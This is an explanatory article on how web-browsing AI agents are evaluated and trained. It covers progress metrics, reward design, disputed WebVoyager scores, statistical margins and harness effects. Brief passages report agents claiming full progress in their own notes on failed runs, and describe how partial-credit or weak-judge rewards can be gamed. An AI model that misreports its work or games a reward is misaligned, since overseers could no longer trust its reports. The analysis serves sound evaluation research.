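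Say the task is to produce a sales report for February, with four subgoals: open the reports page, enter the start date, enter the end date and run the report. An agent that stops after entering both dates has a progress of 75%. If an agent clears one of the dates by mistake, Δ for that step is −25 points. The completion step is the first at which progress reaches 100%. Any later actions are overrun, except one to give the answer or stop.

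The audit also gave each failed run one main cause, based on the earliest error that seriously reduced its chance of success. These are the causes of GPT 5.5's 102 confirmed failures with written guidance and a 25-step limit:

| Main cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Scrolled up and down without finding anything new | 32 |
| Ran out of steps before reaching the necessary page | 13 |
| Answered before it had the evidence | 13 |
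| Issued an invalid action | 9 |
| Left a form or edit incomplete | 8 |
| Repeated exactly the same action | 7 |
| Chose the wrong item, person, date or number | 6 |
| Clicked without any effect and didn't correct it | 4 |
| Kept repeating or rewording a search | 3 |
| Guessed without support from the page | 3 |
| Went back and forth between pages | 2 |
| Other | 2 |

Various kinds of repetition account for 44 of the 102 failures, so detecting loops would be a sensible first fix. At most one run failed mainly because the agent completed the task and then didn't stop properly. That is much better than InternVL's record in the simulated houses, although the reviewers had already regraded some runs with bad endings as successes.

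Forty of the failed runs used all their steps and left enough evidence to measure progress. Their highest progress averaged 56.2%, and eight of them reached at least 80%, but none reached 100%. The agent's own notes were less reliable. In seven of the 102 failed runs, the agent reported 100% progress, so progress still has to be checked on the site itself.

### Training on the final result

Developers also use terminal rewards to train agents, and the missing information can affect which training method looks better. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, trained a small model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The model attempts each task several times, and a judge grades the runs. Each run then gets an "advantage":

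advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If one of four runs succeeds with a reward of 1 and the other three fail with 0, the successful run's advantage is about +1.73, and training applies it to every step, including any pointless clicks. Every step of a failed run gets about −0.58, whether the run did everything correctly except press "Save" or never found the page.

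Yang and colleagues discard any group of runs that all succeed or all fail, because there is nothing to compare. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G runs contains both outcomes is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. For groups of eight, that is 94% when p is 30% but only 15% when p is 2%. A weak model therefore learns little from hard tasks, even if the training method is good.

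In the experiment, the gain from reinforcement learning depended heavily on the starting point. On the hard tasks of Online-Mind2Web, it added only 2.3 points when it began from the original model, but 22.3 points when the model had first learned to imitate 412 successful runs by a larger one. Someone who compared two training methods from different starting points could easily credit the method with a gain that was due to the 412 examples.

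A higher score after training also doesn't necessarily mean better browsing. To earn the reward, a run had to use the required format and end with a "done" action. Repeated format errors earned a negative reward. A model could improve just by learning these rules. Over 80 rounds of training, the average run fell from 14.0 steps to 8.9, which could mean more direct routes, earlier stopping or both. The model also wrote about obstacles in 23.7% of steps, up from 14.2%, so the way it worked probably did change. Measuring the completion step and the overrun before and after training would help separate better routes from better stopping.

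### Web-Shepherd's score for every step

A process reward model tries to supply the missing information by scoring each step. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *WEB-SHEPHERD*, trained one for web agents. Web-Shepherd first turns the user's instruction into a checklist of L subgoals. For each action the agent might take, it then estimates the probability that each subgoal is complete or in progress:

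step reward = average over the L subgoals of [P(complete) + 0.5 × P(in progress)]

If two of four subgoals are certainly complete, one is certainly in progress and one hasn't begun, the reward is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.625. The model averages several such estimates.

The team tested it on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite. At each step the agent proposed five actions, and the harness carried out the one with the highest reward. The table gives the number of tasks completed:

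| How the action was chosen | GPT-4o-mini agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice, no scoring | 39 | 52 |
| Highest score from GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 40 | 44 |
| Highest score from Web-Shepherd (8 billion parameters) | 57 | 65 |

Web-Shepherd raised the weaker agent's success rate from 23.6% to 34.5%. The extra proposals don't explain this, because scoring them with GPT-4o-mini instead added only one completed task. That weaker scorer also lowered the GPT-4o agent's total by eight tasks, so frequent feedback can do harm if it is inaccurate. With Web-Shepherd, the weaker agent's gain of 18 tasks is a little over two standard errors, and the GPT-4o agent's gain of 13 is less certain.

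Web-Shepherd also makes mistakes. It sometimes gave a low reward to scrolling that would have revealed the answer at the next step, and some of its checklists included filters that the website didn't have. An agent trained to maximise these scores would learn from the errors too.

Kim, Chae and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work, so their results show that step scores can help an agent choose actions, but not that training on them produces a better model. Newer methods do train on step scores. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) divides each run into groups of actions that serve the same subgoal, scores both the actions and the groups, and uses the scores to adjust the advantage.

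*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a model trained this way may learn steps that look plausible while becoming less reliable. Final rewards carry a similar risk if the judge is weak. When Yang and colleagues used an untrained 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, training rewards were higher than with their usual judge, but real success was much lower. A comparison of training methods should therefore measure task completion with a checker or judge that none of the methods used in training.

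### Should unfinished work earn credit?

The main objection to partial credit is that users need finished tasks. Someone who asked for a PDF gets nothing from an agent that opened the export menu and selected the right format without producing the file. Yet with partial credit, the agent would score 75% for completing three of four subgoals.

Progress also tends to come early, when the work is easy. By GPT 5.5's own notes on WebArena-Lite, its first two actions added 42.6 points of progress on average, and its sixth added 4.2. The choice of subgoals also affects the score, because Gan and colleagues normally weight them equally. Splitting "find the product" into "open the shop", "search" and "open the product page" would raise the score of every agent that finds products but can't buy them.

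In training, partial credit can reward an agent for repeating the same actions. If the agent earned credit for each increase in progress and lost none for decreases, it could keep earning credit by setting and clearing the same filter indefinitely. Subtracting credit for decreases prevents this, because the total then equals the agent's progress at the end of the run. But an agent could still earn most of the credit without finishing any task.

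These are good reasons not to rank agents by progress alone, but researchers can report progress as well as final success. Chung and colleagues report final success alongside exploration and execution, and *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) records partial success separately from its main metric. Researchers can then rank agents by final success and use progress on the failed tasks to help explain the ranking.

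How much partial progress should count also depends on the task. One Odysseys task asks for a spreadsheet of ten knee surgeons, and a user could still make good use of nine. But correctly filling in nine of the ten fields on a booking form is of very little use if the agent never submits the form.

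## Why do published scores on the same live-website benchmark disagree?

Published scores on a live-website benchmark disagree because the websites keep changing and each team decides which tasks to keep, where to run them and what to do when a site blocks the agent. OpenAI reported 87.0% on WebVoyager for its browser agent, but three other teams scored it between 61.0% and 70.9% on WebVoyager or a revised version of it. Comparing scores from different tests can therefore rank the wrong agent first. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 71.4% is well below the 87.0% OpenAI reported, but Claude beat OpenAI's agent by 10.4 points when one company tested both on the same day.

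### What each team decided for itself

WebVoyager's creators haven't kept its 643 tasks up to date. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues had two people examine every task for *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), and compared 11 published results, which ranged from 44% to 90.5%. Some agents were better than others, which explains part of that range, but the tests also differed.

More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, such as a hotel search for January 2024, and became impossible once those dates passed. *Agent-E* (2024) added eight months to the dates, while *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent*, by Zunic, moved the years forward by one. The choice of new date affects difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a booking site's calendar one month at a time. Some teams also changed the wording of tasks. Skyvern's developers replaced a request for a five-star cookie recipe with one for at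 least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find.

The agent's location matters too. ESPN's homepage shows or hides ice hockey depending on the visitor's country, and sites in the EU often open with a cookie notice. Agent-E ran from India and Runner H from the United States. The other developers in the audit didn't report a location.

Many sites also try to keep programs out with CAPTCHAs, small tests meant to be easy only for people. Agent-E and Wilbur counted a blocked run as a failure, while the other papers in the audit didn't explain how they scored one. *Surfer 2* switched between internet addresses to avoid blocks and moved all the Google Search tasks to Bing.

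Retries alone can raise a score by several points. *Fara-7B* (2025), Microsoft's paper on a small browsing model, describes a larger system that generated the model's training data. Retrying after browser and website errors raised the larger system's WebVoyager score from 49% to 53%, and a commercial browser-hosting service raised it to 55%.

Grading also differed. Browser Use's developers reviewed by hand the runs that their judge model had marked "failed" or "unknown", but not the ones it had passed. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and a judge misgrades 10% of both the successes and the failures, the recorded score is 74%. If reviewers then restore only the missed successes, the score rises to 82%, because the failures that were wrongly passed still count as successes.

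### The tasks that went missing

Zunic reports a score of 89.1% after removing 55 tasks as impossible. That should leave 588 tasks, the number in the audit, but Zunic gives 586 and doesn't account for the other two. On 586 tasks, 89.1% is 522 successes. The agent's score on all 643 tasks would have been between 81.2% (522/643), if it had failed all 57 missing tasks, and 90.0%, if it had passed them all.

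If developers remove d of the original N tasks and their agent passes k of the rest, its score on the full set must lie between k/N and (k + d)/N. Two other developers removed tasks. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) mentions 35 broken tasks, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) describes a set of 559 tasks that remained after the team updated the dates and dropped tasks that were still infeasible.

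| Agent | Tasks kept | Published score | On all 643, if it failed the rest | On all 643, if it passed the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 586 | 89.1% | 81.2% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 559 | 88.9% | 77.3% | 90.4% |
| OpenAI's agent | 608 | 87.0% | 82.3% | 87.7% |

OpenAI's agent comes last in the published scores but first if every removed task counts as a failure. The second ranking is no fairer, because it penalizes agents for tasks that had become impossible, such as booking a room for a date that has passed. Google DeepMind tested nine months after OpenAI, so it probably had more of these tasks to remove. But Akkil and colleagues found that many of the 55 tasks Browser Use's developers called impossible were only difficult, and removing difficult tasks inflates a score.

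One recommendation is to remove a task that no longer works from the benchmark for everyone and recalculate all earlier scores. That requires each developer to publish results task by task, which would also let readers compare two agents on the tasks both attempted. On Online-Mind2Web, Browser Use later avoided the problem by keeping all 300 tasks and accepting a few failures from sites that had changed or gone offline.

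### Operator at 87% and at 68.6%

Akkil and colleagues also built a revised benchmark of 535 tasks. A script fills in dates relative to the day of the test, for example 20 days ahead. Each task names its website, and an agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails. In the original benchmark, an agent stuck on a recipe site could try a search engine. The team recommends running every agent from a US internet address.

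The rules for interruptions are meant to separate the agent's mistakes from problems with websites. A person may step in only to deal with a CAPTCHA on a site the task needs. The agent may retry only if something external clearly caused the failure, such as a CAPTCHA, a request limit or a temporary outage. It may not retry after a reasoning or navigation error, or after a crash in its own software.

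Two researchers graded every run against written criteria for that task. They agreed 95.9% of the time, or on all but about 22 of 535 tasks. At the pass rate they recorded, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.9, so their verdicts are much more trustworthy than those of WebVoyager's original judge model.

OpenAI's Operator scored 68.6% under these rules, with 100% on Apple's site and 35% on Booking.com. The revised benchmark is also harder, so OpenAI's procedure may not explain all of the 18.4-point drop from 87%. The team judged about 15% of the original tasks too easy, because a model could answer them from memory or with one search, and about 10% of the new set needs deeper reasoning or more navigation. If Operator had passed all of the easy tasks and failed all of the harder ones, replacing the easy tasks with the harder ones would lower its score from 87% to about 76%, leaving about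 8 points unexplained.

The stricter rule about websites and the grading could each account for some of those points. OpenAI used WebVoyager's automatic method with GPT-4o as the judge. If that method wrongly passed tasks at the rate Rosset and colleagues measured, a true score of 76% would be reported as about 87%. OpenAI also allowed 200 steps, against 15 in the original WebVoyager experiments, and warned that its score might not be comparable with earlier ones. Most of Akkil's team works for Emergence AI, which makes a competing agent, although the criteria and the annotation tool are public.

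*Fara-7B* reports a score of 70.9% for OpenAI's model on WebVoyager. All the retest scores were at least 16 points below the published figure, but each retest changed several things at once, so the results don't show which of OpenAI's choices mattered most.

### Four models on the same day

Running the agents side by side removes many of these differences. Browserbase, the hosting company whose service the *Fara-7B* team used, tested four models on the same tasks with the same websites on the same day, and people graded the runs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) sets the results beside the scores that developers had published:

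| Model | Developer's WebVoyager score | Browserbase's WebVoyager score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 88.9% | 79.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | | 69.4% |
| OpenAI's agent | 87.0% | 61.0% |

Gemini's lead over OpenAI's agent grew from 1.9 points to 18.9.

Scores on live websites can depend on when each agent runs. Suppose agents A and B would pass 60% and 55% of tasks if every site worked, but on Tuesday the sites used by a tenth of the tasks are down. If A runs on Tuesday and B runs on Wednesday, when the sites are back up, A scores about 54% and B appears better with 55%. If both run on Tuesday, they score about 54% and 49.5%, and A keeps most of its lead. A more careful team would also have both agents attempt each task within minutes of each other and alternate which goes first.

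Running the agents on the same day doesn't make the other conditions neutral, however. According to Browserbase's *Training & evaluating browser agents*, the company had also helped to train the Gemini models, and it set the limit at 75 steps. Having 75 steps instead of 200 may have hurt OpenAI's agent more than the others. Browserbase published the scores and records of all its runs, so rivals can check them.

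### Faults on demand

Developers can also study unreliable websites by creating the faults themselves. Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, placed a program between the agent and the website that can delay a page or replace it with an error message. They tested three agents, all using GPT-4o, on WebArena, WebVoyager and REAL, a set of 112 tasks on copies of popular sites. They then repeated the tests with an added instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

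| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added fault | 12.4 | 17.0 | 42.0 |
| Network error | 3.7 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Network error, told to refresh | 7.1 | 3.6 | 41.0 |
| Server error | 5.3 | 7.1 | 30.0 |
| Server error, told to refresh | 9.0 | 8.9 | 41.0 |

Many runs ended early. On WebArena the average run fell from 12.6 steps to about 3, because the agent declared the task infeasible instead of reloading the page. The WebVoyager agent coped better with server errors because its harness sends it to Google when a page fails. With the added instruction, it recovered almost completely from both kinds of error. (The paper's text gives a much smaller gain for server errors on WebVoyager than its table of results does.)

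A model whose harness prompt includes an instruction to refresh could therefore outscore a better model on a day when pages fail often. Models also differ in how they react without that instruction. When scripts on REAL's pages loaded slowly, GPT-4o reloaded 46 times in total, Qwen2.5-VL 37 times and GPT-OSS 15 times. These models are old, and newer ones may well recover more often. Training can also help. In the journal version of *WAREX* (2026), Kara and colleagues trained a small model on examples of recovery, which raised its recovery rate by 88.9% in relative terms.

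### Real orders that never go through

Live benchmarks have mostly asked agents to look things up, because testing them on purchases could place hundreds of real orders. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 153 tasks on 144 live sites, including buying groceries, booking appointments and applying for jobs. A person first completes each task and identifies the network request that would make it final. When an agent sends that request, the browser records its contents and blocks it before it reaches the site.

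ClawBench ran eight models in the same harness with a 30-minute limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest at 33.3%, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 26.1%, while GPT-5.4 scored only 6.5%. On Odysseys, another live benchmark, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 scored nearly the same. The median GPT-5.4 run on ClawBench made four tool calls and sent no requests to any website, so the model's low score mainly reflects runs that ended before any real browsing.

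Scores also depend on how blocked runs are counted. Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Sonnet's failed runs and found that bot-blocking systems contributed to eight. If the same share holds for all 102 failures, excluding the affected tasks would raise Sonnet's score from 33% to about 42%.

ClawBench's rules are also lenient in letting a run pass if something stops it at an allowed point after it has completed every earlier step. The eight models passed 215 runs in total, but only 111 runs triggered the block on the final request. A team that required the final request would have recorded at most about half as many successes.

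The verdicts on GPT-5.4 are also less reliable than they look. The judge model and people agreed on 85% of GPT-5.4's runs, but only on failures. The judge passed 10 runs and people passed 13 different ones, which accounts for all 23 disagreements. Sonnet's lead holds under either set of verdicts, since people passed 53 of its runs.

### Live sites or copies?

Self-hosted sites are better for measuring small differences between models because researchers can reset them, repeat the test a year later and change one condition at a time. Live runs are harder to repeat, and their cost can limit how often a team reruns them. On ClawBench, for example, Sonnet cost $7.51 per task.

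Self-hosted copies of websites leave out much of what makes the live web difficult, including what Browserbase lists as cookie notices, CAPTCHAs, advertising frames and slow-loading content. An agent can also become very good at the few sites in a self-hosted benchmark without being able to handle an unfamiliar one. For someone deciding whether to let an agent do their shopping, a live test is much more informative, even if nobody can reproduce it exactly.

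Zhang and colleagues point out that Sonnet 4.6 scores far higher on established benchmarks than on ClawBench, and present this as a gap between controlled tests and the real web. But the tasks also differ, because ClawBench's require filling in long forms and making purchases. Giving an agent the same tasks on a live site and on a faithful copy would show how much of the gap comes from the live web.

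## How large must a gap be before it means anything?

If two web agents have each run only once, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 5 percentage points on WebArena's 812 tasks, or about 10 on WebArena-Lite's 165. Smaller gaps can mean something if researchers compare the agents task by task and repeat the runs. A gap is less trustworthy when someone has picked the best of several results, because part of the best score is luck.

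### Where chance comes in

A benchmark contains only a sample of the possible tasks, and another 812 tasks on the same websites would suit some agents better and others worse. A model's output also varies from run to run. Even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most probable next token, small rounding differences in the hardware can change its choice. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times in each of 12 configurations. The best and worst runs of a configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and temperature 0 didn't reduce the variation.

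Small differences early in a run can grow. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 and 0.10 on two attempts at the same expense claim.

The website adds variation too, since a server can time out or a page can load slowly. This variation may be small over short periods. *PersonaTrail* (2026) repeated some of its live-web tests three times at temperature 0, and the scores had a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points.

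Some recent models score very consistently from run to run. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 desktop tasks, and 48 of the tasks received the same score every time. That shows what Astra would score on those 50 tasks again, but not how it would do on 50 others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation between runs "prediction noise" and the variation from the choice of tasks "data noise". Rerunning an agent reduces only the prediction noise. Someone who cares only about these tasks can ignore the data noise, but most people use a score to judge how an agent would do on similar work.

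### The margin around one score

For a success rate p on n independent tasks, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error with every score. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. When two agents are tested separately, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or about 1.4 times that of one score if the two standard errors are similar.

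| Tasks | Score | Standard error | 95% margin, one score | 95% margin, gap between two such scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 35% | 3.7 points | ±7.3 | ±10.3 |
| 330 | 50% | 2.8 points | ±5.4 | ±7.6 |
| 812 | 50% | 1.8 points | ±3.4 | ±4.9 |

On Steel.dev's tracker, 3.1 points separate the first and third WebArena systems. At their scores, the margin of error for the difference between two systems is a little over 4 points, so the order of the top three could be chance. Astra's score of 90.8% has a margin of error of about 8 points, despite its consistency, because it comes from only 50 tasks.

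### The same tasks for both agents

Agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If two agents attempt the same set of tasks, an unusually easy set raises both scores, which removes much of the luck from the gap between them. To benefit from this, researchers need each agent's result on each task, not just the two totals.

In the WebArena-Lite audit by Gan and colleagues, with a 25-step limit and corrected verdicts, GPT 5.5 completed 63 of 165 tasks with the written guide and 57 without it. It solved 20 tasks only with the guide and 14 only without it. The standard error of the gap is 5.3 points if the two scores are treated as independent, but 3.5 points if the results are compared task by task.

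The exact paired test leaves out the 131 tasks where both runs had the same result. If the guide made no difference, each of the other 34 would be equally likely to favour either side, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance that 34 tosses split at least as unevenly as 20 to 14, in either direction:

p = 2 × [C(34,20) + C(34,21) + … + C(34,34)] / 2³⁴ = 0.392

C(34,20) is the number of ways to choose 20 tasks out of 34. A useless guide would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time. For p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, the split would have to be 24 to 10, a net gain of 14 tasks. Six gains and no losses would also pass, with p = 0.03, although the net gain of six is the same as in the audit. (For the 15-step comparison, Gan and colleagues print p = .549, which fits a split of 7 to 4, the one among tasks that had a guide. The full split of 8 to 5 gives .581.)

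The guide may still help, but the experiment was too small to tell. The 95% interval for its effect runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 10.

With one run per condition, it's also unclear how many of the 34 changes (20.6% of the tasks) the guide caused. When Guan and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini twice under identical conditions, both runs scored 52.5%, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome.

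Gan and colleagues see stronger evidence in the number of actions. On the 20 tasks solved only with the guide, the average fell from 15.0 actions without it to 8.9 with it. But the runs without the guide all failed on these tasks, and failed runs are often long because the agent gets stuck. A fair comparison would also include the 14 tasks solved only without the guide. If the runs without the guide were shorter on those tasks, much of the apparent reduction would come from how the tasks were picked.

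### Tasks from the same template

WebArena's tasks aren't independent, as the standard error formula assumes they are. Its 812 tasks come from 241 templates, and tasks from the same template often need the same page and steps. For example, an agent that can't find the bestsellers report will probably fail the tasks that ask for January's, February's and March's bestsellers.

Miller's correction adds a term for how far results within a group move together. If every template had the same number of tasks, m, and ρ were the correlation between results within a template, the correction would multiply the standard error by

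√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

WebArena has about 3.4 tasks per template. At a score of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 3.4 points if ρ, the correlation between results on tasks from the same template, is 0. It is 5.1 points if ρ is 0.5 and 6.3 if ρ is 1, in which case the benchmark effectively has only 241 independent tasks. Miller found that correcting for this kind of correlation tripled the standard error on one set of reading questions and raised it by just 10% on another, so the effect has to be measured for each benchmark.

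*WebArena Verified* reports template-level averages with 95% intervals. It calculates the success rate within each template and then averages those rates. If an agent passes all five tasks from one template and fails the only task from each of two others, its task average is 5/7, or 71%, but its template average is 1/3, or 33%. Averaging by template keeps a template with many tasks from dominating the score. Because tasks from the same template are not independent, the interval also has to be based on the spread between templates, not on 812 separate results. The *WebArena Verified* documentation shows a template number in each task's record, so anyone can regroup old results by template.

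Benchmark designers disagree about whether to build tasks from templates. *WebChoreArena* does, with about 4.5 tasks per template, on the grounds that similar requests can require quite different runs. Ishmam and Marino avoid templates because they tend to produce redundant variations. But their benchmark tests each of 231 goals on six versions of a website, so its 1,386 tasks aren't independent either.

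### Average, at least once, every time

Repeated runs can be summarised in three ways, and they answer different questions. Imagine that agent A always solves the same five of ten tasks, while agent B has a 50% chance on every task. After three runs, the expected results are:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 50% | 87.5% |
| Tasks solved every time | 50% | 12.5% |

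B is better for someone who can recognise a bad result and try again, and A for someone who wants to know in advance which tasks are safe to hand over.

Bjarnason and colleagues give formulas for estimating, from m runs of a task, the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in a smaller number of runs, k, and the chance that it succeeds in all k. If c of the m runs succeed, the first estimate is 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) and the second is C(c, k)/C(m, k). Averaged over tasks, these are called pass@k and pass^k. A pass@5 score is not comparable to another agent's single-run score.

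Real web agents lie between A and B. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* gives these percentages for its plain agent on WebArena's 187 shopping tasks:

| Model | Average of three runs | At least one run | Every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.8 | 54.0 | 42.2 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 46.0 | 54.0 | 38.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.5 | 46.5 | 27.8 |

Gemini and Qwen each solved 101 tasks at least once, but the number solved in every run was seven higher for Gemini. In the same experiments, with equal steps, the plain agent sometimes beat the agent with a memory module in one run and lost to it in another, so a team that ran the comparison only once could have reported either result.

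Repeated runs matter even more for agents that learn during the test, because an early failure changes what they remember for later tasks. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a GPT-5-mini agent three times on WebArena. On the 180 GitLab tasks, its best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points, and adding ReasoningBank widened that gap to 7.8. Across the whole benchmark, ReasoningBank raised the average from 54.8% to 56.3% (p = 0.23). That test compares only the run averages, so it doesn't account for the choice of tasks.

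The order of the tasks mattered more, which three repeats in the default order would not have shown. WebArena's default order begins with easier tasks. In one shuffled order, the agent with ReasoningBank scored 49.8%, below the agent without memory.

### How many tasks and runs?

Before an experiment, researchers can work out the smallest real gap they would probably detect. Miller's formula for agents tested on the same tasks, with K runs each, is

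smallest gap = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n)

Here ω² measures how much the difference between the agents' chances of success varies from task to task, and σ² is the variance between runs of one agent on the same task. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% threshold. The table assumes that the agents' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between the agents.

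| Tasks | One run each | Three runs each | Ten runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 14.1 points | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| 330 | 9.9 points | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| 812 | 6.3 points | 4.3 | 3.4 |

(Miller uses 1/9 for ω² in this case, but the stated assumptions give 1/12, which the table uses.) These thresholds are higher than the margins above because a real gap of 5 points will often look smaller in a single experiment. Correcting for templates would raise them further. Comparing agents whose results are more alike, such as one model with and without a guide, requires fewer tasks.

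### When the average hides the failures

Two agents with the same average can also differ in how badly they fail. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on five tasks, with ten runs per task. The agents had to collect trade records from a simulated data service that returned errors and duplicates, so this isn't a browser benchmark. Scores run from 0 to 1 and fall when records are missing or wrong.

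| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.930 | 0.924 |
| Worst run | 0.00 | 0.787 |
| Average of the worst fifth of runs | 0.720 | 0.799 |
| Share of runs scoring at least 0.9 | 72% | 60% |

The averages are almost equal, but Haiku never failed badly, while GPT-5 more often did very well. The last row favours GPT-5, so neither model is ahead on every measure of reliability. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues conclude that models with similar averages rank differently when judged by their worst case.

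For these two models, the evidence is weak. GPT-5 scored zero in only one of its 50 runs. Its next nine worst runs scored about 0.80, so without the zero it would match Haiku on the third row as well. If Haiku failed completely in 2% of runs, it would have a 36% chance of completing 50 runs without such a failure. The worst run is also an awkward measure because its score can fall but never rise as researchers add runs.

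GPT-4o's case is more convincing. It ranked fifth by average, and its worst score was zero. In 30 further runs of one task, it succeeded 14 times. It began every run by requesting page 0 from a service whose pages start at 1. In the 14 successful runs it then tried another page number, while in the other 16 it kept repeating the request. This is a specific weakness in recovering from errors, and a single run would have shown either a perfect score or a zero.

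### Picking the winner afterwards

Suppose a team tries an agent with six page formats and reports the best score. If the formats are equally good and scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, as in Ye and colleagues' GitLab runs, the reported score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. A rival's score from a single run isn't inflated this way. Picking the best result from several step limits, prompts or scoring rules has the same effect. In the guide experiment above, someone who chose the step limit and the verdicts afterwards could have reported a gain of anywhere from zero to eight tasks.

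The bias grows when there are many candidates and few tasks. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested GEPA, a method that generates and selects prompts, on two tasks. With 16 examples for choosing between prompts, the winners appeared to gain 25 points on both tasks, but their real gains on new examples were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 examples, the apparent gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9, so the larger sample removed most of the exaggeration.

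A leaderboard's top score is still partly luck even if every developer submits just one run, because picking the highest score favours lucky runs. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect by repeatedly drawing tasks at random from a benchmark and ranking the models again. On 14 benchmarks, none of them for web agents, it estimated that the leader's score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points. The estimate was 0.9 points for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 500 tasks, where the top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

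Readers usually can't see how many attempts lie behind a published score. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before a lead stopped being convincing. The answer depends on how alike the variants are, since trying near-copies is less likely to produce a high score by luck. Of 394 leads between neighbours on one language-model leaderboard, 391 were too small to be convincing even if nobody had tried any variants. Neighbours on a long list are bound to be close, but this is still a good reason not to read much into a difference of one place.

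A team can search for the best format or step limit without inflating its result by choosing the setting on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another, with all tasks from the same template in the same set.

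## Should every model run in the same harness, or each in its own best one?

Researchers should run every model in the same harness if they want to compare the models themselves, and in the harness its makers recommend if they want to compare the products people can use. However, a ranking from one harness may not hold in another. On 300 live-web tasks, OpenAI's o3 beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 10.7 points in one harness and lost to it by 9.3 in another. Researchers need to run every model in each of several harnesses to find out whether a ranking holds.

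### Three designs

| Design | What the models share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed harness | Tasks, scoring and one harness | Which model does better in this harness? |
| Grid | Tasks, scoring and several harnesses | How much depends on the model, on the harness and on the pairing? |
| Recommended harness | Tasks and scoring | Which complete agent does better? |

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) accepts only the first two as valid comparisons of models. In the third, each model runs in a different harness, so the harness is a confound.

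Swapping harnesses changes many things at once, so researchers need a rule for what counts as part of a harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison on medical tasks, keeps the tasks, model version, serving software, context window, time limit and random seeds the same across harnesses. It counts everything that comes with a harness as part of it, including prompts, tool formats and rules for retrying and stopping. Any extra model calls a harness makes, for example to summarise earlier steps, count towards the run's budget.

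### Splitting the variance

Suppose two models each run in two harnesses, with these success rates in percent:

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 54 | 52 |
| Model B | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Average | 45 | 57 | 51 |

A's average is 1 point above the overall average of 51, and X's is 6 points below it. If these two effects simply added up, A would score 51 + 1 − 6 = 46 in X. It scores 50, and the extra 4 points are the interaction, which is the effect specific to pairing A with X. The interaction is +4 or −4 in every cell of this grid.

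The variance is the average squared distance from the overall average, and it splits exactly into three parts:

- model: (1² + 1²) / 2 = 1
- harness: (6² + 6²) / 2 = 36
- interaction: (4² + 4² + 4² + 4²) / 4 = 16

The total is 53, so the model accounts for 2% of the variance, the harness for 68% and the interaction for 30%. The models still differ within each harness, but the model's share is small because A wins by 10 points in X and loses by 6 in Y, and these differences nearly cancel out in the averages.

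The shares also depend on which models and harnesses are in the grid. Adding a very weak model would raise the model's share, and adding a very bad harness would raise the harness's. Real scores also contain a fourth part, the variation between repeated runs, which researchers can't separate from the interaction if they have only one run per cell.

### A controlled experiment on coding tasks

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that on long tasks, with models of similar strength, the harness often affects the score at least as much as the model does. They draw on control theory, the study of systems that correct themselves through feedback. A model has access only to what the harness puts in its prompt, including any record of earlier steps. They conclude that recovery from errors depends on the harness and doesn't improve with a better model.

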